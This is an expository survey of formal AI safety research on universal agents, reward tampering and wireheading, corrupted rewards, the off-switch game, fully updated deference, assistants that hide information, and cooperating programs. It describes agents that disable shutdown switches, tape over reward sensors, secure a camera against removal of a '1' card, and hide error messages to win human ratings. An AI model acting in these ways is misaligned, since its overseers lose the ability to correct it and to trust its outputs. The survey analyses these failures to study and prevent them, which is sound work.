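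Catt's thesis contains a stronger result, from a paper with Cohen and Hutter. If an agent approaches the best policy in every computable environment, then for any event, such as the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event eventually happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. This is because, as long as the event has never happened, some program fits everything the agent has seen and also predicts that the event would bring high rewards from then on. The agent has to keep testing such possibilities. The proof assumes that the real environment never becomes so good that nothing could improve on it.

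Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor, and calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They guarantee only that the agent will eventually perform about as well as the mentor. The practical lesson is that developers shouldn't want a system that is free to break things in order to explore everything.

### Agents that model each other

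AIXI assumes that a program could simulate its environment. No program can simulate AIXI, so AIXI gives no weight to environments that contain a second AIXI. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian agents who play a known game repeatedly approach a Nash equilibrium if each of them gives some weight to the others' actual policies. Game theorists call this weight a *grain of truth*, and two AIXIs playing each other lack it.

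In small cases, it is easy to ensure that each player's hypotheses include what the other will really do. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each considers only policies of the form "cooperate until step *t* or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". The best response to uncertainty about *t* is another policy of the same form, so the other player has already considered it. But if we add "copy the other player's last move" to the list, the best response may no longer be on it. Before Leike's thesis, nobody had found a large class of policies that contains the policies of the agents who reason about it.

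Leike's solution uses *reflective oracles*, which Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI developed from ideas of Christiano's. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program may consult the oracle too, which could create a paradox. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Both answers would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer when the probability equals *p*.

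An agent with such an oracle can weigh every environment that a program with the oracle could simulate. It can choose between two actions by asking the oracle once which is worth more. The agent is therefore itself a program with the oracle, so it belongs to the class it reasons about.

Leike also proved, working from a sketch by Fallenstein, that an ordinary algorithm can approximate one of these oracles ever more closely. The algorithm gives rough answers to the first few questions and checks them for contradictions. It then adds another question and more precision, revising earlier answers whenever it gets stuck. Each answer eventually settles because there are only finitely many possible rough answers at each stage.

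A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With dogmatic priors, the first player could repeat "heads, heads, tails" for ever while the second always plays heads, even though the second wins only a third of the time. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is within any fixed margin of its best response approaches 1 in any computable environment. They may still settle into a bad equilibrium, such as the two delivery robots barging at the narrow door for ever.

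Several papers addressed this in 2025. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* presents the theorem for every computable game, whether or not the players know the rules, using only strategies that an ordinary algorithm can approximate. It also answers a question from a 2023 paper by Catt and colleagues about Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The answer is a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

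*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that are part of the world they predict, and adds a second construction that serves the same purpose as a reflective oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to this problem, partly because it is easier to approximate than the original AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat a machine that improves itself.

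### Agents that can reach their own rewards

A real agent is part of its environment, so it may be able to change its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would choose to. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can replace its points rule with "one point per step, whatever happens". If it judges the future by the rule it will have at that time, it makes the change, because 1 point per step is better than 0.8. If it ignores the possibility that its rule could change, it has no reason to avoid the rewrite and may make it by accident. If it foresees the change and judges the result by its present rule, it refuses, because the altered robot would stop cleaning.

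Only the last design is safe from this kind of tampering. But a robot with this design protects its present rule, so it also has a reason to stop its designers from correcting a bad one.

Protecting the rule doesn't help if the rule is to collect reward from a sensor that the robot can tape over. Everitt and Hutter proposed *value reinforcement learning* in another 2016 paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function and maximises its estimate of that utility. It may take only actions for which its forecast of the reward matches the forecast it would make if the reward accurately reported the utility. Taping the sensor fails this test because the robot forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty, whereas an accurate sensor might show less. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions, but they must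 give the agent sensible initial beliefs about utility.

Rewards can also go wrong without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats sensor faults, software bugs, badly written rewards and wireheading as one problem. Every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a *corruption function* turns the true reward into the observed one. In a boat-racing game, for instance, a real agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring well but losing every race. The observed reward in the lagoon was high, but the true reward was zero.

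Without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can reliably do well. Suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward, while baking cakes gives it less. The shower's reward may be false, but the robot would observe exactly the same things in a mirror-image world where every true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r* and the corruption differs to compensate. Because the robot can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves identically in both, so if its true reward averages 0.7 in one, it averages 0.3 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

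Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't guarantee that a reward-maximising agent will do well. Suppose there are 100 risky states, at most two are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can lose 0.99 per step, almost the maximum. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, and it does the same in a world where the observations are identical but that state has the lowest true reward.

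An agent can lose less to corrupt rewards by choosing at random among the states that look best. Imagine 100 states, of which one shows a reward of 1.0 but is truly worth 0. Nine show 0.9 and are worth 0.9, and the other 90 show less and are worth less. A maximiser goes to the state showing 1.0 and earns nothing. An agent that picks at random among the ten states showing the highest rewards earns (9 × 0.9 + 0) / 10 = 0.81 on average. More generally, if the top *k* states all show at least *r* and at most *q* of them are corrupt, a random pick earns at least (1 − *q*/*k*) × *r* on average. Taylor had proposed this approach, called *quantilisation*, in 2016.

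The example assumes that the agent can reach the state it picks and stay there, that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and that the designers know roughly how many states are corrupt, so that they can choose *k*. If ten corrupt states showed 1.0, the same agent would earn no true reward.

The average also doesn't show the one-in-ten chance of ending up in the corrupt state. That risk is tolerable when the worst outcome is 0. If the corrupt state were a disaster worth −100, the average would be (8.1 − 100) / 10, or about −9.2, and any of the other 99 states would be a better choice.

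The other remedy is to give the agent better information. An ordinary RL agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt state's high reward against other evidence. This changes if the agent can also learn about states from elsewhere, for example from stories or a supervisor's careful evaluations. Suppose there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. If the agent learns in both states that the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, it can trust those values, because they could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent that sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second can't rule out that both true rewards are 0, or that both are 1.

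A majority vote gives the right answer if the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2*q* other states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. This works for faulty sensors, but not if the supervisor makes the same mistake everywhere, because then all the votes are wrong.

Causal diagrams let Everitt and Hutter treat these cases in one framework. Their 2018 paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, draws graphs for three set-ups, in which the designers program the reward, a person hands it out, or the agent learns a reward function from people as it goes along. In their model of an agent inside its environment, the agent's next policy depends on its current policy, the state of the world and its action, or πₜ₊₁ = f(πₜ, sₜ, aₜ). The graph separates two predictions that are easy to confuse: what happens if the agent adopts a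 policy now and something may alter it later, and what happens if it follows that policy for ever.

*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, a later paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, replaced this report. It uses causal influence diagrams to distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The robot does the first if it rewrites its points rule and the second if it tapes over the sensor. Designers can deal with the rewriting by having the robot judge plans by its current rule. They can remove the reason for taping the sensor by basing the reward on the robot's best estimate of the state of the floor, which takes the tape into account. Combined, such principles can keep tampering from being a useful step towards an agent's goal, but they don't ensure that the goal is a good one.

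### An agent with no use for power

Many safety researchers expect a capable agent to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed not to. The agent sits in a sealed room with a human operator and works in episodes of fixed length. It maximises only the reward the operator gives it before the current episode ends, and opening the door ends the episode. Any effects the agent has outside the room therefore come too late to increase that reward.

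The agent still has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could learn a wrong model, such as one in which the reward depends on a record that somebody outside the room can change later. This model might fit the evidence just as well as an accurate one, and an agent that used it would find power over the outside world useful. The design therefore penalises models that need a lot of memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that a model of the room and the relevant parts of the outside world needs more memory than an accurate model of the room alone. If so, a strong enough penalty eventually leaves the agent with a harmless model.

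A human mentor does the exploring, as in the work with Catt, and the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. The safety guarantee also holds only eventually, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous model early on. I am least sure of the memory assumption, which is plausible but very hard to check.

Cohen took this line of work to Oxford. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) considers what happens without the sealed room. In the paper's example, a box displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera reads the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.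 It then receives a reward of 1, so a capable planner would try to secure the camera against anyone who might remove the card. The argument needs several assumptions, including that the agent plans well over a long time and that the test loses it little reward.

The most recent of these papers, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), is also the closest to current practice. Developers often train a language model with rewards while penalising it for straying from an earlier model that imitates human text. The paper showed that this penalty can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, such an imitator gives some probability to a person doing something simple and strange. If it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a person repeating one action for ever, the total penalty for doing so is about ln 1,000, or 6.9, however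 long the behaviour lasts, while the reward may keep growing. The agent can therefore steer into an unfamiliar situation and exploit it with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model in this way and found some evidence that the problem could matter in practice. They propose using an imitator that requests help when it is uncertain.

### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

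Leike's thesis treats AIXI as a description of strong AI with the details left out, rather than as a plan for building it, and notes that neural networks easily outperform programs that approximate AIXI. This concedes part of a fair objection, that AIXI has little to do with neural networks because a network has limited memory, updates its beliefs imperfectly and may not plan at all.

Everitt and Hutter reply that intelligent agents have a reason to become more like the Bayesian ideal, since departing from it reduces their reward. They also see a loose resemblance between neural networks and this ideal, in that training favours some of a network's vast number of possible settings, much as a prior favours some environments. They warn against reading too much into the resemblance.

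*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a stronger case, based on how developers now build large models. Training a huge network to predict internet text rewards it for compressing that text, so the network can roughly approximate AIXI's universal predictor, and can do so more closely as it grows. The paper adds, citing Catt's 2023 research among others, that the predictor could in principle perform most of AIXI's functions. Adding search and planning would then produce a general agent. Many practical RL programs estimate the value of actions directly, without a model of the environment, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* now describes a universal agent that does the same.

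I think the reply succeeds for some theorems and not for others. The impossibility result for corrupt rewards covers every policy, including any that a network computes, because the proof does not depend on computing power. The dogmatic prior result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some priors are disastrous. A network's training may well produce a sensible prior, and the theorem gives no way to check whether it has. Thompson sampling's guarantee is the least useful to a developer, because it requires the real environment to be on the agent's list and may take arbitrarily long to have any effect.

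Everitt's work is therefore the most directly relevant to safety. Anyone designing a reward must decide where the information comes from and which rule the agent uses to judge its future, and his theorems are about those decisions. Catt's thesis is relevant to one practical choice, how much to let a system explore, but much of it is about universal agents for their own sake.

Leike's thesis belongs with the clear cases because it states a safety motive. In the concluding chapter, Leike warns that AI may threaten human existence, argues that reducing the risk requires a formal theory of strong AI, and offers the thesis as groundwork. The theorems are mostly about what "optimal" could mean, and Leike later moved to experiments. Five of the seven theses are clear cases, two of them from ANU.

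## Berkeley: machines that are uncertain about what people want

Everitt and Hutter had an agent treat its rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. Work at Berkeley added a person who knows the goal and can respond to what the machine does. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that an incomplete or mistaken incentive puts a machine at odds with the people it works for, and that the machine should therefore stay uncertain about their true goal. Most of the examples are from everyday life, such as social media feeds, but Hadfield-Menell also warns in the introduction that a very capable machine with the wrong goal could threaten human existence.

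The thesis adapts text from eight co-authored papers. The chapter on misalignment draws on a paper about obedience led by Smitha Milli and one about incomplete goals led by Simon Zhuang. Zhuang therefore deserves as much credit as Hadfield-Menell for the theorem on incomplete goals, perhaps the most striking result in the thesis. The chapter on uncertainty covers the off-switch game, inverse reward design and a study led by Ellis Ratner. Much of the last two technical chapters comes from papers led by Dhruv Malik and Lawrence Chan.

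### Older ideas about incentives

Much of the groundwork came from outside AI safety. Economists had long studied the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to do something that no contract can fully describe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strongly rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can damage the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend less time teaching creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs.

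Employees usually have interests of their own, but they also fill the gaps in a contract with common sense and social norms. A machine has only the goal its designers gave it, which sounds easier to manage, but Hadfield-Menell points out that it won't fill gaps this way unless somebody builds it to.

The other main ingredient was *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be pursuing. The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Two of Hadfield-Menell's three supervisors had worked on the problem long before the thesis. Russell set it out with Andrew Ng in 2000, and Abbeel developed it with Ng in 2004. Other researchers had also modelled assistants that infer a user's hidden goal. The Berkeley group added the idea of treating the person as a player who can adapt to the machine, and asked what this meant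 for shutdown and for badly written goals.

### Goals that leave something out

Suppose a robot makes a morning drink for someone who is half asleep and sometimes orders the wrong one. If the robot always obeys, it will sometimes make the wrong drink. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot that learns the person's tastes can do better by occasionally overruling an order.

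But suppose the person likes rich drinks and sometimes orders a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. If the robot's model doesn't include calories, the light orders look like mistakes, so it starts to overrule them. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features still did worse than an obedient robot after 100 choices. Extra, irrelevant features only slowed learning. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include more rather than fewer.

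A machine can also do harm by pursuing an incomplete goal too well. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a system that ranks posts on a social network. People care about advertising revenue (*A*), engagement quality (*B*), content diversity (*C*) and community well-being (*D*), and the total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Space and attention are limited, so *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can't exceed 100. The designers can measure only *A* and *B*, and they tell the system to maximise those.

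Suppose *A* and *B* start at 3 and *C* and *D* start at 6, for a total of 18. As the system raises *A* and *B* together, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. The system continues because *A* + *B* can still grow, and it stops when *A* and *B* are about 7.1 and *C* and *D* are 0. The total is then only about 14, so a weaker system that stopped halfway would have left people better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a much more general result. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad, which tends to happen when the things people value compete for resources and each extra unit of a thing adds less value. Maximising any goal that omits one of those things then eventually drives total value below any given level, provided the omitted thing can fall far enough. For example, suppose two goods share a fixed budget and people value an amount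 *x* of each at −e^(−*x*). With none of either, the total value is −2. Moving 3 units from the second good to the first lowers it to about −20, and moving 6 lowers it to about −403.

The proof assumes a machine that pursues its goal to the limit, but it works for any method of optimisation. Unlike many of the ANU theorems, it therefore doesn't require unlimited computing power.

One remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything that its goal doesn't mention. If *C* and *D* have to stay at 6, then *A* and *B* can rise only to about 3.7, and the total improves from 18 to 19.5. This is difficult because the machine has to detect what it is affecting, including things nobody thought to measure. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal as they notice what is getting worse, which can in theory raise the total to 20. But this works only if the machine lets people interrupt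 it.

### Sharing a goal that only one player knows

An assistance game describes this relationship formally. It has a set of states *S*, actions for the person and the robot, and a rule giving the probability of the next state after each pair of actions. It also has a set Θ of possible goals, each with a probability. The person knows the true goal θ, while the robot starts with only these probabilities. Both players receive the same utility, U(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair maximises the expected discounted sum of utility, Σ γᵗ U.

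Because the robot is learning, the person has a reason to teach it. Suppose the two are making either a sandwich, which needs two portions of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Someone who wants soup should start with the tomatoes, since only the soup uses them. If the person starts with bread, the robot can infer that they want the sandwich. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss this, because both recipes need bread.

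A robot can learn a goal much better when the person demonstrating it tries to teach. Hadfield-Menell simulated people who showed a robot how to move around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen goals. When the demonstrator collected as much reward as possible, the robot later lost an average of 11.3 points because it had learned the goal incorrectly. When the demonstrator chose an informative route, the loss was 0.2. With ten features to learn about instead of three, the losses were 16.1 and 4.3 respectively.

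The gains depend on the robot interpreting the person's choices by the same rule the person uses to make them. Suppose a person is still finding out which coffee they like, and repeats an order after a good cup but switches after a bad one. A robot that knows this rule can work out how good each cup was. A robot that expects the reverse rule will mistake good cups for bad ones, and may serve the worst coffee every day. Neither rule is mathematically better than the other, so a solution that works on paper could fail with a real person who has never heard of the rule it relies on.

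### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know *U*, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

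Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even though it expects the action to be good.

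This holds for any beliefs the robot might have. A perfect judge turns every loss into a 0 and leaves every gain unchanged, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

But people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth (1 − *e*) × 1.8 − *e* × 0.8 = 1.8 − 2.6*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below about 0.31. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err less often when more is at stake. The person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. In the same example, waiting is worth about 1.62 with β = 1 but only 0.84 with β = 5, so in the second case the robot does better to disable the switch.

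They also derived a formula for cases where the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*), where π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most attractive to an uncertain robot whose supervisor can tell good actions from bad ones. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing from waiting, and loses something if the person might err. Sometimes people want a robot that doesn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

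The theorem assumes that the delay itself does no harm and that the robot begins with accurate beliefs about what the person might want. The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence of what they want. If it treated shutdown as a random event, it would never strictly prefer to wait.

Above all, the machine must pursue the person's utility rather than a reward signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward. If such an agent expects more reward from tampering than from shutdown, uncertainty about the state of the world gives it no reason to choose shutdown.

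*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches to shutdown. The Berkeley approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want, and is attractive because it gives the agent a positive reason to accept correction. The other two are to adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, or to build an agent that plans as if shutdown could never happen.

### When the machine stops deferring

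That reason weakens as the robot learns. Suppose it watches the person for a year and becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +3. Acting at once is now worth 2.95, while waiting is worth 2.97 − 2.99*e*. The robot now waits only if the person errs less than about 0.7% of the time, whereas at the start it would have waited at any error rate below 31%.

Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen to them, but it may have a better reason to study them until it has nothing left to learn, and then ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a version of the problem. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

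Defenders can reply that this would be fine. If the machine really has learned what people want, a person who wrongly overrules it 1% of the time makes things slightly worse by their own standards. It also seems unreasonable to want a machine that draws sensible conclusions from evidence but never draws any about people.

This is a good reply if the true goal is among those the machine considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and might ask, but if every goal it considers involves paperclips, no answer will lead it to make something else. The coffee robot that knew nothing about calories had the same fault, which more evidence didn't fix.

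Carey raised this objection before starting the Oxford thesis on incentives. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot computes 2 + 52 = 54 instead of 2 − 52 = −50. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants, so it ignores both advice and the order to shut down.

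In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action really is worth −50. This loses the person 2.5 points on average, and they can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so the robot isn't worth having. If the designers instead hard-wire it to obey the switch, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. That is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the places where the switch works.

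Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other precaution has failed, so a button that works only if the programmers got the robot's beliefs right will fail when people most need it.

Designers could make the robot consider a wider range of goals, and the simulations of the coffee problem suggest that a range that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise describes a balance between performance and confidence that shutdown will be possible.

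The theorem still holds, but the objection limits how useful it is for safety. Uncertainty gives a well-designed machine a reason to accept correction while it learns, but it is much weaker protection against a machine whose designers were wrong about what it should be uncertain about.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

*Inverse reward design* tries to protect against one such mistake, in which designers write a goal without anticipating a situation the machine will later meet. The machine treats the written goal as a clue to what the designers wanted and takes into account the setting in which they wrote it.

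In the thesis's main example, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses a map of grass and dirt to reach a target. They test it on maps that have no lava, so they never decide what reward to assign to lava. The robot then has to cross a map where the shortest route goes through lava, and if it follows the written reward literally, it takes that route.

With inverse reward design, the robot infers which true goals would have led sensible designers to write this reward. It assumes that designers whose true goal is *w* write a reward *w̃* with probability proportional to exp(β × *V*), where *V* is the value, according to *w*, of the behaviour that *w̃* produces on the *test* maps. Those maps have no lava, so goals that make lava terrible and goals that make it wonderful explain the written reward equally well. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but is fairly confident about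 grass and dirt.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough to change the robot's route. Suppose the short cut across the lava saves 4 points, and the robot's possible values for lava are −10, 0 and +10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell has the robot plan for the worst case instead. In that case the short cut loses 10 − 4 = 6 points overall, so the robot goes around the lava.

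In simulations, the cautious robots crossed lava less often than the literal ones, even when they had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. All the robots had more trouble when a classifier had sorted the squares into known types, because the classifier could mislabel lava as a target. The method also makes a robot cautious about anything new, so it would avoid a field of gold as carefully as a field of lava.

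Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan extended the idea to several written goals. Designers write a separate reward for each test setting, and the robot looks for a single true goal that explains all of them. In experiments with human participants, writing separate rewards took less mental effort than writing one that had to work everywhere, and the robots still performed well in new settings.

This is probably the part of the thesis that developers could use most directly, because it changes how a machine interprets an objective without requiring anyone to write a perfect one. But the machine still needs some way to represent whatever its designers forgot, even if only as an unfamiliar pattern of sensor readings.

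### Other Berkeley students

Shah's research belongs to the same programme. One paper, which Hadfield-Menell discusses, starts from the fact that people have usually arranged a room before a robot enters it. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over, so the robot can learn something about their preferences before anyone instructs it. This also gives the robot a reason to disturb as little as possible. Another paper treats demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as the same kind of evidence, since in each case a person chooses one option from a set. A robot can then learn from all of them with one method.

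Daniel Filan, the podcast host, had worked on agent theory before coming to Berkeley, writing with Everitt about agents that can modify themselves. Filan's later research was mainly on neural networks, including whether a trained network divides into distinct groups of neurons. This shows that an interest in agent theory didn't always lead to a thesis on it, but one case is too few to show that the department or the job market steered students away from the subject.

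Emmons studied what happens when people can't see everything an AI system does. With Leon Lang, Russell and others, Emmons showed that training a system on human feedback can reward it for hiding error messages, because people rate its work more highly when they don't see the errors.

### Would a helpful assistant ever hide information?

A system that hides errors to get better ratings is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shared a person's goals exactly would ever have a reason to hide things too. The paper was a collaboration between the Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon groups, with Russell and Conitzer as senior authors, and appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2025.

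In their model, each player may see only part of the state of the world. An assistant's action *interferes* with observations if another action would have had the same effects but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first by discarding information.

Sharing a goal often removes the reason to hide errors. Suppose an assistant tries to install some software, succeeds half the time, and can choose whether to record the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a record, running the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. With a record, the person runs it only when the software works and gains 0.5 points on average, so the best assistant for their shared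 goal reports its failures.

In other games the best assistant has to hide something. Suppose a person sees a list of available software versions, but only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the computer, and the assistant can only remove versions from the list. If two are available and only one works, the person picks correctly half the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the bad one. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes this kind of interference.

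This seems to contradict a classic theorem that free information never hurts someone who decides alone. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, they can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which they couldn't learn from the full list. When Emmons and colleagues judged the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions, they proved that an optimal solution without interference always exists.

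The assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers. Suppose it wants to know whether the person prefers computers with graphics processors, but the only two available have ordinary ones. It could mislabel one as having a graphics processor, see which the person chooses, and use the answer when it later makes a similar choice for them. The person could reveal the same preference through a prearranged code, but real people are unlikely to have one.

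A third reason is that people sometimes decide better with less information. For example, one setting for a command might be worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. As in the off-switch game, the person is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference looks small. With β = 1, they get about 3.86 points on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant should offer the summary.

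If the two players can send each other messages freely, the assistant no longer needs to hide things to pass on what it knows or to find out what the person wants. The third reason for hiding things remains, and in practice messages take time and people misunderstand them. In a simulated choice between five products, hiding options did nothing but harm if the assistant had no private information. The more it knew that the person didn't, the more options it was worth hiding, up to the point where hiding them threw away too much of what the person knew.

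These results concern perfect assistants, and even computing an optimal policy for such a game can be impractically slow. Still, they show a problem with a rule that many developers might find obvious, that an assistant should never withhold information. Following the rule strictly will make some assistants less useful. Relaxing it also lets a system with bad goals hide things, and from outside its behaviour may look much like a helpful assistant's.

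Emmons conceived the project and ran the experiments, while Oesterheld led the theoretical work and proved the main results.

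## Carnegie Mellon: cooperation between agents that can read or simulate each other

The assistants in the Berkeley work share a person's goals, even when they hide things. Most of Oesterheld's other research is about agents that work for people with different goals, such as the two delivery robots that barge at the narrow door. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether such agents could do better if one could read the other's program, run it, or recognise it as a copy of itself.

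No copy of Oesterheld's thesis has turned up, so the papers are the best record of the doctorate. One of the main ideas predates the work with Conitzer. In the single-authored paper *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a short program that cooperates with copies of itself by simulating them. Similar ideas had already appeared in informal online discussions, including Jessica Taylor's version for agents with a reflective oracle.

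Conitzer's background was in computational game theory, which studies how hard it is for a computer to find equilibria and other solutions to games. He and Sandholm had studied how hard it is to find the best Nash equilibrium of a game, rather than just any equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer were both at Duke when they published their first paper on delegation in 2021. It combines their interests by introducing a new way for agents to avoid conflict and analysing how hard it is to find such a way.

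### Repetition and disarmament

Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote FOCAL's research agenda as a list of ways to reach cooperation, starting with those that also work for people. The most familiar is repetition. If the delivery robots meet every day, each can give way until the other barges, then barge every day after that. With discount factor γ, a robot gets 3/(1 − γ) if both always give way. If it barges today, it gets 5 today and 1 on every later day, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Giving way is at least as good if γ is at least ½.

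But some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation in repeated games can also collapse suddenly. In an earlier model by Conitzer and a student, news of bad behaviour spread through a social network, and a gradual change in the parameters could shrink the largest cooperating group from everybody to nobody.

Players can also reach cooperation by disarming, where they take turns giving up some of their options and each checks that the other has kept its side of the agreement before going further. Telling whether this can succeed in a given game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. But players can always reach cooperation this way if they can also give up particular ways of randomising. That would be an odd promise for a person to make, but a programmer could add code that rules those out.

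### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each firm submits a program instead of choosing what its robot does. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "give way" or "barge". A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither firm can do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, although others had described similar games since 1984.

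The simplest cooperative program gives way if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise barges. If both firms submit it, each earns 3. If only one firm submits it, the other faces a robot that barges, so it earns at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs which compare code can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to hurt it. For the robots, that minimum is 1.

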